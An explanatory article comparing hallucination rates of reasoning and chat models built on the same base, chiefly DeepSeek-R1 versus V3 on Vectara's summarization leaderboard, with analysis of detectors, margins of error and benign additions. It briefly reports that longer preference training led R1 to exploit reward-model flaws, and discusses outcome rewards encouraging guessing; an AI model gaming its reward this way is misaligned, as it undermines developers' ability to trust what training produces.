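# Do reasoning models hallucinate more than chat models built on the same base?

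## What is being compared, and what counts as a hallucination?

In early 2025 the software company Vectara reported that DeepSeek-R1 added unsupported content to 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek developed both models from the same pretrained network. Both are large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, while V3 normally answers at once. Researchers say a model hallucinates when it produces fluent statements that are false or that its source material doesn't support.

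The two models share a base, so the gap between their hallucination rates seems to measure how reasoning training affects reliability. How well it does so depends on how DeepSeek made each model, what the testers counted as an error, and what they divided the number of errors by.

### How developers make a chat model and a reasoning model

Development starts with pretraining. Developers tune a neural network's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, on trillions of tokens of text until the network predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. After a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since both patterns occur on web pages.

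All training after that point is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Sometimes the reward comes from a second network, a reward model, which estimates how well people would like a response; this is preference training. For a maths problem with a known solution, a short program can score the response by comparing its final answer with the reference. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is an outcome reward. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, define it in its most common form: 1 if the output belongs to the set of correct answers, 0 otherwise.

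Developers post-train a chat model mainly to follow instructions and please users, and it answers without a long reasoning phase. They post-train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, to write long reasoning, called thinking text, before it answers.

DeepSeek used the same reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization, for both V3 and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own report on the reasoning model, describes the calculation. The model generates 16 responses to each question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If 4 of the 16 answers to a maths problem are right and only correctness is rewarded, the average reward is 0.25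 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek also rewarded responses that separated the reasoning from the answer in the required format, with the same weight as correctness, and when training R1 it added a reward for reasoning in a single language. No reward on these problems depended on whether the statements in the reasoning were true.

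### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

Both models are built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The base model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for any one token.

DeepSeek made the chat model V3 by fine-tuning this base on 1.5 million examples, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek generated the maths, coding and logic examples with the help of an internal version of R1, whose answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted. It therefore trained specialist models on a mixture of ordinary and R1 responses, and kept their good outputs as training examples for V3. For creative writing, role-play and simple question answering, an earlier chat model drafted the responses and human annotators checked them. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, with rule-based scoring wherever a rule could settle the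 answer and a reward model elsewhere, so the chat model was also trained with outcome rewards.

R1 began again from V3-Base. As a first experiment DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the base model directly, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The product, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of a 2024 American school mathematics competition, but its thinking text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained R1 itself in four stages:

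1. It gathered several thousand reasoning prompts, sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each, kept the ones that were correct and readable, and had V3 rewrite them in cleaner form. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. Supervised training of this kind, on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, is cold-start fine-tuning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an added reward for thinking text that stays in one language.
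3. It sampled many responses from the model that came out of this and kept about 600,000 correct ones. To these it added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual question answering, translation and the like, some of them straight from V3's fine-tuning set. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning on the checkable problems, and in the last 400 of them added general requests with preference rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

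DeepSeek therefore built R1 from V3-Base, the same base as the V3 chat model, and not from the finished chat model. The reinforcement learning in the second stage affected the final R1 only indirectly, because the third stage started again from V3-Base and trained it on examples generated by the second-stage model.

V3 and R1 each influenced the other's training. DeepSeek trained V3 on maths data that an early R1 helped to produce, and trained R1 on examples that V3 had rewritten and on part of V3's fine-tuning data. V3 also judged pairs of responses for R1's helpfulness reward. It compared each pair four times, and DeepSeek trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs on which V3 had a clear preference. That reward covered only the final answer, not the thinking text.

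These preference rewards complicate any claim that R1 shows what outcome rewards do, because the model that wrote R1's summaries had also learned to write answers another model would prefer. DeepSeek limited them to 400 steps because longer runs led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model (reward hacking). Even so, the final stage changed R1's writing considerably. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares open-ended answers, R1's win rate rose from 62.1% before that stage to 87.6% after it, while its maths and coding scores mostly moved by a few points.

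Most tests leave out R1-Zero, although it is a purer example of training by outcome reward. The usual comparison also leaves out the base model. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare reasoning models with their base models, but running V3-Base was too expensive and no company offered access to it, so they compared R1 with V3. They group reasoning models by how they were trained: cold-start fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, as for R1; reinforcement learning alone, as for R1-Zero; and distillation, which is supervised training on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by distillation, training Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples it had used for R1.

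### The Qwen models

Vectara reported a similar gap between two models from Alibaba's Qwen team, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental release from late 2024. It is less certain that this pair was built on the same base.

Qwen's model card for *QwQ-32B-Preview* lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the base model. If this is literally true, the Preview was trained from the chat model, and comparing the two would show what further training did to a finished chat model. But the entry may mean only that the Preview belongs to the Qwen2.5 family. The rest of the card doesn't settle this, since Qwen gives the training stage only as "Pretraining & Post-training". The announcement is no more specific in the passage that the software developer Willison (2024) quoted on 27 November 2024, where Qwen describes a model with time "to ponder, to question,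 and to reflect". Qwen names no dataset or reward in the card or the quoted passage. Explaining the Preview's errors by outcome rewards therefore assumes that Qwen used them, which is plausible for a reasoning model of that date but not stated in either place.

Qwen disclosed more about the successor, QwQ-32B, whose release Willison (2025) noted on 5 March 2025. The model card, *QwQ-32B*, lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the post-training, and the hosting site's model tree shows the true base model, Qwen2.5-32B, as the parent. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source model QwQ-32B matches DeepSeek-R1* describes two phases of reinforcement learning. In the first, a program checked maths answers and a server ran the model's code. In the second, Qwen added general reward models alongside rule-based checks. This order resembles R1's, with outcome rewards first and rewards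 for general quality later.

The Preview and QwQ-32B both have 32.5 billion parameters and 64 layers, so they are easy to confuse in a table of results. Vectara compares a chat model with the Preview, while Li and Ng compare the same chat model with the later QwQ-32B. A finding about one reasoning model may not hold for the other.

### What a shared base holds fixed

A reasoning model and a chat model form a same-base pair if their post-training started from the same base model. The two share an architecture, a size and pretraining data, so differences in these cannot explain why one gets more facts wrong. This makes same-base comparisons more informative than a ranking of unrelated models.

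A reasoning model and a chat model built on the same base still differ in their fine-tuning data, mix of rewards and form of output. About three quarters of R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples are maths or code, and the average example runs to more than 5,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek was careful to keep V3's examples concise. A reasoning model also produces thinking text before its answer, and the answer may be longer or laid out differently for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

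Testers also introduce differences through the settings and prompts they choose. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one; at zero, known as greedy decoding, it never does. DeepSeek evaluated R1 at a temperature of 0.6 because greedy decoding made long outputs repetitive, and Qwen recommends the same value for QwQ-32B for the same reason. A tester who runs every model at zero is therefore using a setting that the reasoning models' developers warn against, while one who follows each developer's advice may end up comparing models at different temperatures. Prompts raise a similar problem. Yao and colleagues gave the chat and reasoning models the same three worked examples for fairness, but Guo and colleagues report that worked examples consistently lower R1's performance.

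A gap in hallucination rates between a reasoning model and a chat model built on the same base therefore reflects the combined effect of all the choices that differ between them. Attributing the gap to the reasoning, or to the outcome reward, requires further evidence from comparisons that hold the other choices fixed.

### Unfaithful content and factual errors

The word hallucination covers both unfaithful content, which is content in an answer that the supplied source text does not support, and false content. The two need different tests. Suppose a news item reads, in full, "The Louvre will close on Monday because of a strike." A summary that says the museum will close "because of a strike over pay" is unfaithful, whether or not the staff are striking over pay. A summary that mentions "the Louvre in Paris" is also unfaithful, although the museum is in Paris. Unfaithful content that is true,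 or reasonable by common knowledge, is called a benign hallucination. If the newspaper had the day wrong, a summary that repeats "Monday" is faithful to the source but false.

A factual error is a false statement about the world that a model makes from memory, without a source text. Yao and colleagues' examples include two reasoning models that gave wrong answers to questions about other language models. In fact, Qwen2 has no version with 3.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters.

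The same dataset can test for either kind of hallucination, depending on how it is used. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, comes with Wikipedia excerpts that contain the answers. Yao and colleagues removed the excerpts and gave the models only the questions, so they tested memory rather than reading. Vectara's test instead gives the model a source to summarize. A model could improve at one task while getting worse at the other, so a result about summaries is weak evidence about trivia, and vice versa.

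Some figures published as hallucination rates fit neither definition well. Li and Ng, for example, ran a test from the HaluEval benchmark in which the model receives a question with two candidate answers and must pick the factually correct one. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong picks, so a model can score badly without making anything up.

### What the errors are divided by

When a model answers from memory, each question ends in one of three ways: the answer is correct, the answer is wrong, or the model abstains, which means that it declines to answer or states that it does not know. Suppose a tester puts the same 100 questions to an invented same-base pair, with these results:

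| | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 40 |
| Wrong | 35 | 50 |
| Abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrong answers over attempted questions | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly | 46.7% | 83.3% |

The reasoning model abstains on 30 fewer questions than the chat model. Of these 30 additional attempts, 15 are correct and 15 are wrong, so its accuracy rises by 15 points even though it also makes 15 more errors.

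All three percentages are called hallucination rates, but on these numbers they lead to different conclusions about whether the reasoning model is worse. Dividing the wrong answers by all 100 questions gives the chance that a user's question gets a false answer. Li and Ng use this version for their free-text tests, where they report the share of untruthful answers. Dividing by attempted questions (correct plus wrong) measures how far a user can trust an answer the model gives, and here the reasoning model does slightly better. The last row divides by the questions that the model failed to answer correctly (wrong plus abstained). The chat model abstained on more than half of these questions, and the reasoning model on one in six.

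That last figure needs the most care because it measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it doesn't answer correctly, and is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will meet. A model with 90 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions scores 80%, which looks far worse than the 50% scored by a model with 10 correct answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions.

Which of the two invented models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and an abstention counts for nothing, the models tie, because the chat model scores 25 − 35 = −10 and the reasoning model scores 40 − 50 = −10. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer does less harm than that, so the reasoning model is better. When a false answer can do real damage, as with a question about drug doses, the chat model is better. A training reward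 of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else gives no penalty for a wrong answer, which is the starting point of the argument that outcome rewards teach models to guess.

Many reports give only accuracy, which is not enough to calculate any of the three rates. Guo and colleagues report that R1 correctly answers 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions, compared with 24.9% for V3. The other 69.9% and 75.1% are wrong answers and abstentions in unknown proportions, so R1 may have produced more false statements than V3 or fewer.

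## How large was the gap that Vectara measured?

Vectara's figures are easier to interpret than the SimpleQA scores of R1 and V3, because Vectara counts errors directly. It reports the share of summaries that are unfaithful, and the models in its comparison almost never refuse to summarize. The measured gap still depends on how Vectara decides that a summary is unfaithful and on how many documents it tested.

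### How the leaderboard works

Vectara sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Its customers need models that add nothing to those documents, so Vectara ranks models by how faithfully they summarize a text. Vectara published the first ranking in November 2023, in *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*.

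The test set is about 1,000 short documents, most of them from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, according to the documentation of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors worked at Vectara, also lists BBC News and Wikipedia as sources. It gives a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents have 42 words or fewer. A model has little to condense in a text that short, and anything it adds must come from elsewhere. One document is a single sentence that identifies Veeru Devgan as an Indian stunt choreographer and film director. In 2023 a Google model, PaLM Chat, turned it into a paragraph about his family and career, some of it false.

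Vectara gives every model the same prompt, instructing it to stick to the text of the passage and concisely summarize the core information. Vectara doesn't specify in the prompt whether that rules out benign hallucinations. When it relaunched the leaderboard in 2025, it added explicit bans on inference and on using the model's own knowledge.

Vectara set the temperature to 0 for all models, although DeepSeek had found that greedy decoding made R1's long outputs repetitive. It called V3 and R1 through DeepSeek's own service and ran the two Qwen models from their published weights.

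Some models refuse to summarize some documents, usually because a word in a news story sets off a content filter. Vectara treats a response of five words or fewer as a refusal. So that no model gains by refusing, Vectara says it calculates hallucination rates only on the 831 documents that every model summarized. Refusals can hardly explain the gaps discussed here, because R1, V3 and both Qwen models summarized 100% of the documents, and the OpenAI and Google models in the comparison summarized at least 99.3%.

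Vectara then runs its classifier, HHEM 2.1, on each summary together with its source. HHEM scores the summary from 0, if the source does not support it, to 1, if it is fully consistent with the source. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the source passage covers only the plot of the film *Boyhood* and the years of filming, and a summary that also named the director and writers scored 0.2576. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of such summaries.

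The rate is the share of summaries that fail, regardless of how badly, so one added adjective can count as much as an invented paragraph. The rate also doesn't measure how good the summaries are. Vectara acknowledges that a model that copied every passage word for word would score 0%.

Vectara also sells HHEM as part of its platform, so it benefits commercially if hallucination looks like a serious problem and if HHEM looks better than other ways of finding it. It ranks one of its own language models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fifth on the leaderboard with a rate of 0.9%. These interests make it more important that outsiders can check the figures, though they don't make the figures wrong. Vectara has published the summaries, but it has given conflicting descriptions of the classifier. According to the leaderboard's documentation and Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the leaderboard uses the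 commercial version, but Tamber and colleagues report that it uses HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download. If the documentation is right, a researcher with the public version could get different rates from the same summaries.

### The four pairs

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* sets four chat models beside reasoning models from the same four developers:

| Chat model | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate | Gap (points) | Ratio |
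|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 13.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 1.8% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The reasoning model has the higher rate in every pair, but the gaps for DeepSeek and Qwen are more than ten times those for OpenAI and Google. The DeepSeek and Qwen chat models had typical hallucination rates for their time. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on hallucination benchmarks, noted that many leading models scored below 5% on this leaderboard in December 2024. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models scored far above that. In Vectara's 12 August 2025 update of the leaderboard, R1 is between PaLM 2 and Gemma-7B, two older Google models. QwQ-32B-Preview comes directly after Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,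 a chat model with about a twentieth as many parameters.

Only the DeepSeek pair is documented as sharing a base. The Qwen models very probably share their pretraining, but Qwen may have trained the Preview from the finished chat model. Vectara doesn't discuss which base the OpenAI and Google models started from. Google's two models share a name, which suggests a common origin but doesn't prove it, and o1 and GPT-4o have different names.

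The two small gaps can't show that reasoning training is harmless when a developer does it well, because o1 might differ from GPT-4o in its pretraining too. Vectara still leaned towards that view. In February 2025 its head of developer relations, Ofer Mendelevitch, told Semafor that the way a developer fine-tunes a model caused the extra hallucinations, rather than reasoning alone. He argued that a developer training for reasoning has to preserve the model's other abilities, and that DeepSeek "didn't do as good of a job on that". The figures in the table are consistent with his view but don't test it.

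### What the 0.5 cutoff does

A hallucination rate reduces each score to a pass or a fail. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also gives statistics for the scores themselves:

| | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HHEM score | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Median | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Share below 0.5 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

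A typical R1 summary scores about as well as a typical V3 summary, since their medians are almost equal. R1's mean is lower and its standard deviation much higher because it has a longer tail of low scores. The hallucination rate counts only the summaries that fall below the cutoff, and few of V3's do, so even a modest number of additional failures produces a large ratio. The share of summaries that pass is 96.1% for V3 and 85.7% for R1, a drop of about a tenth. The ratio of 3.7 is also correct, but it applies only to the failures, and someone who hears that R1 "hallucinates four times as much" could easily imagine that its ordinary summaries are much worse.

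Vectara's own statistics don't fit well with its suggestion that R1 produces many more borderline summaries than V3. If the 85.7% of R1's summaries that pass all scored 0.91, and the other 14.3% scored 0.45, just under the cutoff of 0.5, the mean would be 0.84 and the standard deviation 0.16. If the failures scored 0.28 instead, the mean would be 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.22, almost exactly what Vectara reported. This is only a rough reconstruction, because real scores are more spread out, but it suggests that many of R1's failures are well below the cutoff. In that case, lowering the cutoff to 0.4, say, would leave most of the gap between R1 and V3 in place.

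V3's reported hallucination rate of 3.9% is inconsistent with the mean and standard deviation of its scores. The cutoff of 0.5 is 0.42 below the mean, or seven standard deviations of 0.06. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of values at least *k* standard deviations below the mean cannot exceed 1/(1 + *k*²), whatever the shape of the distribution. For *k* = 7 that limit is 2%, and rounding in the published figures could raise it to only about 2.4%. The comparison with GPT-4o is also odd, because V3 has a higher mean and a narrower spread but more than twice the hallucination rate.

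V3's published standard deviation or rate may be wrong, or Vectara may have calculated the two on different sets of summaries. If only the standard deviation is wrong, the reported gap in rates is unaffected. If V3's true rate is 2% or less, the gap is larger than reported. Vectara's remark that R1's scores have four times the spread of V3's is less reliable, because V3's standard deviation would have to be at least 0.08 to fit the published rate.

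### The same summaries under LLM judges

Vectara also scored the summaries with LLM judges, following a method from Google described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A language model reads the document, the request and the response, then judges whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. Google averages the scores of three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because models tend to favour their own outputs. Responses that don't properly answer the request also fail, which stops a model from scoring well by writing vague answers.

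Vectara describes its version only as the average of three judges, although its tables give results for each pair of judges. It doesn't explain how it combined the two verdicts, or whether it also failed summaries that didn't answer the request. These are the rates it reported:

| Scored by | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99% | 4.37% | 1.49% | 1.00% |
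| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.99% | 3.09% | 1.39% | 0.90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.69% | 3.89% | 1.89% | 1.39% |

R1 still has a higher hallucination rate than V3 under every pair of judges, but the gap shrinks from 10.4 points to between 1.1 and 1.4, and the ratio falls from 3.7 to about 1.5. For the OpenAI models the order reverses, with o1 higher under HHEM and GPT-4o higher under all three pairs of judges.

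HHEM and the judges disagree mostly about R1. HHEM flags 1.3 to 2.0 times as many of V3's summaries as the judges do, but 3.3 to 4.6 times as many of R1's. R1's summaries must often contain something that HHEM penalizes and the judges don't. It could be unfaithful content that the judges miss, or harmless content that HHEM mistakes for unfaithful content.

Vectara leaned towards the view that HHEM is better at catching hallucinations, because the judges agree with HHEM when it measures a large gap, as for DeepSeek, but not when it measures a slight one, as for OpenAI. This reasoning assumes that the slight gap is real, which is the point in dispute. Vectara called for further investigation and thought it too early to conclude that reasoning training makes models less faithful.

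Independent tests of the two kinds of detector don't settle the matter either. Jacovi and colleagues compared their judges with human verdicts on 402 responses. With the best prompt for each judge, GPT-4o passed 32% of the responses that people had marked as unsupported, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. The judges therefore miss many errors, as they must if Vectara is right. But they also failed between 5% and 17% of the responses that people had accepted, which is more than the share of summaries they failed for any model in Vectara's table. So the error rates from that test, which used longer documents and more varied requests, evidently don't carry over to short news summaries.

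HHEM makes many mistakes too. Tamber and colleagues ran the open version on four datasets of human-labelled summaries and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Guessing would give 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8% when it scored whole summaries, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge with a prompt from the FACTS work, reached 76.6%. Human readers are needed to decide which detector is right about R1, and Vectara later asked annotators to check a sample of the summaries.

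### How much of the gap could be chance

Another set of 831 news items would have given somewhat different rates. If the documents are a random sample of similar texts, the usual 95% margin of error for the gap between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* documents, is

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

For R1 and V3 under HHEM this is 1.96 × √(0.143 × 0.857/831 + 0.039 × 0.961/831), or about 0.027. The gap is therefore 10.4 points, plus or minus about 2.7. Chance in the choice of documents can't plausibly explain it. The ratio is less precise because it depends on V3's small number of failures, about 32 summaries. Its 95% range is about 2.5 to 5.3, so "fourfold" is a fair but loose summary.

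Vectara gives no sample size for the judges' rates. They can't all come from 831 documents, because no whole number of failures out of 831 gives o1's rate of 1.00%: 8 failures would be 0.96% and 9 would be 1.08%. The percentages fit counts out of about 1,005 documents much better. With *n* = 831 for HHEM and 1,000 for the judges, the gaps and margins in percentage points are:

| Scored by | R1 minus V3 | o1 minus GPT-4o |
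|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | +10.4 ± 2.7 | +0.9 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.4 ± 1.6 | −0.5 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.1 ± 1.4 | −0.5 ± 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.2 ± 1.6 | −0.5 ± 1.1 |

Every gap the judges found between R1 and V3 is within its margin of error, so these figures alone can't rule out a gap of zero. They also can't rule out a gap of two percentage points, which would make R1's rate more than one and a half times V3's. Vectara wrote that R1 hallucinates at "significantly higher rates" under all the approaches it tried, but by this calculation the difference is statistically significant only for HHEM. The agreement among the three pairs of judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two pairs share a judge and all three pairs scored the same summaries.

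The evidence for the apparent reversal for OpenAI is even weaker. The gap is half a point, or about five summaries in a thousand, and HHEM's gap in the opposite direction is also within its margin of error. Google's gap under HHEM is 0.5 points, with a margin of about 1.2. The Qwen gap is far clearer, at 13.1 points plus or minus about 2.8. Of the four gaps under HHEM, only those for DeepSeek and Qwen are too large to be explained by the choice of documents.

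The figure of 831 documents may be out of date for some rows of the leaderboard. GPT-4o's 1.5% is impossible with 831 documents, since 12 failures would round to 1.4% and 13 to 1.6%. If Vectara used about 1,000 documents for every model, the margin of error on the DeepSeek gap falls from 2.7 points to 2.5, which makes no real difference. The margins also don't account for the detectors' mistakes. If HHEM consistently misclassified summaries in R1's writing style, adding more documents would not correct the error.

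The calculation also treats the two models' summaries as separate samples, although both models summarized the same documents. Some documents are probably harder for any model. If so, failures tend to coincide, and the true margins are narrower than those in the table. Vectara doesn't report how many documents both models failed on, which determines how much narrower the margins are. With GPT-4o and Claude as judges, the percentages correspond to about 44 failed summaries for R1 and 30 for V3. A paired test would compare only the documents on which exactly one model failed. If R1 also failed on about half of the documents behind V3's 30 failures, the gap of 14 would reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance, but with little overlap it would not.

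## How much of the summarization gap comes from the way it was measured?

HHEM flags 14.3% of R1's summaries, while the LLM judges flag at most 4.4%. Much of that disagreement is over true details that R1 adds to the source text. HHEM counts these as errors, and the judges usually don't. The detectors may also make more mistakes on one model's summaries than on another's, and longer summaries give a model more chances to make errors. These effects apply differently to R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview.

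### Additions that happen to be true

Vectara published four short passages with the details that R1 added to them:

| Source passage | R1's addition |
|---|---|
| Two sentences on *Weekly Idol*, naming the show and its hosts | "South Korean" |
| A note giving the release date of the sequel to the 2011 film *Rio* | "animated" |
| A police report of plants found in "an elaborate grow house" | "cannabis" |
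| Case and death counts "as of 14 March" for an unnamed disease | "COVID-19" |

All four additions are correct but absent from the source, so each is a benign hallucination. The line between a benign hallucination and a reasonable inference is hard to draw, though. Most readers would work out from "grow house" that the plants were cannabis, but they couldn't tell from the *Rio* passage that the film is animated. R1 also called *Weekly Idol* a television show where the passage has only "show", and Vectara didn't count that against it.

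The longest of the four passages has 35 words, so all four are in the shortest quarter of the test set. The one on *Weekly Idol* has 13 words, and R1's summary of it has 16. R1 rewrote these passages as if introducing their subjects to a newcomer, which Vectara calls "overhelping". Such additions can push HHEM's score far below the cutoff, as the added names did in the summary of *Boyhood*. R1's long tail of low scores may therefore come largely from harmless additions.

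To see how common they were, Vectara took a random sample of 50 documents on which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then read both summaries of each document and sorted the hallucinations into benign and non-benign ones:

| | R1 | V3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries read | 50 | 50 | |
| Hallucinated | 46 | 19 | 27 |
| of which benign | 33 | 7 | 26 |
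| of which non-benign | 13 | 12 | 1 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, but 26 of those were benign, so the two models produced almost the same number of summaries with errors that would mislead a reader.

These counts put a rough limit on how much of the leaderboard gap consists of serious errors. If each model summarized 831 documents, R1 failed on about 119 and V3 on about 32. HHEM therefore passed one model and failed the other on at least 87 documents (if R1 also failed wherever V3 did) and at most 151 (if they never failed together), which is 10% to 18% of the test set. In the sample, R1 had 13 non-benign failures and V3 had 12, a difference of 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 by the formula used for the leaderboard gaps. At the top of that range, R1 would have 19 points more non-benign failures than V3 on 18% of the documents, or about 3.4 points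 more over the whole set. At the bottom, it would have fewer than V3. A ten-point surplus of serious errors on these documents is therefore very unlikely, but a surplus of one or two points, the size of gap the LLM judges found, is quite possible.

### How far the 50 pairs can be trusted

The sample depends on the detector it was meant to check. Vectara chose only documents where HHEM judged the two models' summaries differently, so the counts of 46 out of 50 for R1 and 19 out of 50 for V3 don't estimate the models' overall hallucination rates. Vectara warns that this method may also have inflated the share of R1's hallucinations that were benign, which was 71.7%. If HHEM is especially sensitive to small true additions, summaries containing them will be overrepresented. The annotators also didn't review any documents for which HHEM passed both summaries, which make up more than 80% of the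 test set. Either model could have distorted some of those sources in ways HHEM didn't detect.

Vectara does not report how well the five annotators agreed, how it combined their verdicts, or whether they knew which model had written each summary. The split between benign and non-benign cases is the most likely to be unreliable. Tamber and colleagues note that annotators of a similar dataset, FaithBench, agreed poorly on benign and doubtful cases, and that some of its labels are wrong. If a quarter of the summaries marked as benign belonged in the other class, R1 would have about 21 non-benign cases and V3 about 14, a difference of seven instead of one.

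Even so, the difference between the totals, 46 against 19, is large and doesn't depend on the split. The annotators, like HHEM, found that R1 adds unsupported content more often than V3 on these documents, but they also found that most of the extra content was true.

These results can't be applied to the Qwen models because the annotators read only DeepSeek summaries. Nobody knows how much of QwQ-32B-Preview's 16.1% hallucination rate is benign.

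### Whether a true addition is still a failure

For its leaderboard, Vectara prompted each model to "stick to the answers provided solely by the text in the passage". The word "solely" permits little use of common knowledge, and R1 went beyond the passage when it wrote "South Korean". In its documentation, Vectara calls any deviation from the prompt a failure to follow instructions and expects a model that deviates here to struggle with other instructions too. V3 deviated less often with the same prompt.

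The objection matters in practice to companies that buy retrieval software. Suppose a hospital asks for a summary of a note that reads "the patient should stop taking the tablets on Friday". A model that inserts the name of the most likely drug will usually be right. When it is wrong, the doctor can't tell from the summary, because the guess looks like the facts taken from the note. The kind of guessing that produced "COVID-19" from a date and some case counts would be dangerous here, however often it was right on news items.

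The passage about 14 March never names the disease, but a summary that names it is more useful to a newspaper reader. FaithBench allows for this by counting additions that a reader would find "acceptable or welcomed" as benign hallucinations.

The leaderboard gap for R1 is therefore mostly real when measuring how often a model obeys an instruction to add nothing, which Vectara's customers have good reason to care about. Ordinary readers have good reason to care how often a summary misinforms them, and the gap mostly disappears on that measure.

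Vectara's prompt for the relaunched leaderboard explicitly bans outside knowledge. It also forbids preambles, limits a summary to 20% of the original length, and gives models a fixed sentence to use if a text has too little content to summarize. The length limit would have allowed a summary of the *Weekly Idol* passage only two words.

### What each detector catches

Vectara also compared its detectors with the annotators' verdicts on the 100 summaries. It tried an LLM judge with three prompts: a plain question about whether the summary contained hallucinations, Google's FACTS prompt with its instruction to think step by step, and a version of that prompt that also asked for a sentence-by-sentence analysis of the response. The last two rows below, added here to Vectara's results, use the annotators' counts to show the agreement a detector would reach by passing every summary or by flagging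 every summary.

| Detector | Agreement on R1 | Agreement on V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| LLM judge, plain question | 14% | 63% |
| LLM judge, step by step | 17% | 67% |
| LLM judge, sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |
| Pass every summary | 8% | 62% |
| Flag every summary | 92% | 38% |

The plain judge almost never flagged R1's additions and did barely better than a detector that passes everything. The step-by-step judge uses the same FACTS prompt as the judges that found the small gap between R1 and V3, so its 17% agreement on R1 helps explain why that gap was small. Telling the judge to go sentence by sentence raised agreement on R1 to 78%, which suggests that it can detect these additions but doesn't treat them as errors by default. Vectara acknowledges that this stricter prompt also made the judge too harsh on V3.

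HHEM's 88% looks less impressive beside the last row, because 46 of the 50 R1 summaries were hallucinated and a detector that flagged all 50 would have reached 92%. By the design of the sample, HHEM flagged exactly one summary in each pair, or 50 of the 100, while the annotators marked 65. Agreement of 88% and 70% means 44 + 35 = 79 matching verdicts and 21 mismatches. Since the annotators marked 15 more summaries than HHEM did, HHEM must have missed 18 hallucinated summaries and raised 3 false alarms.

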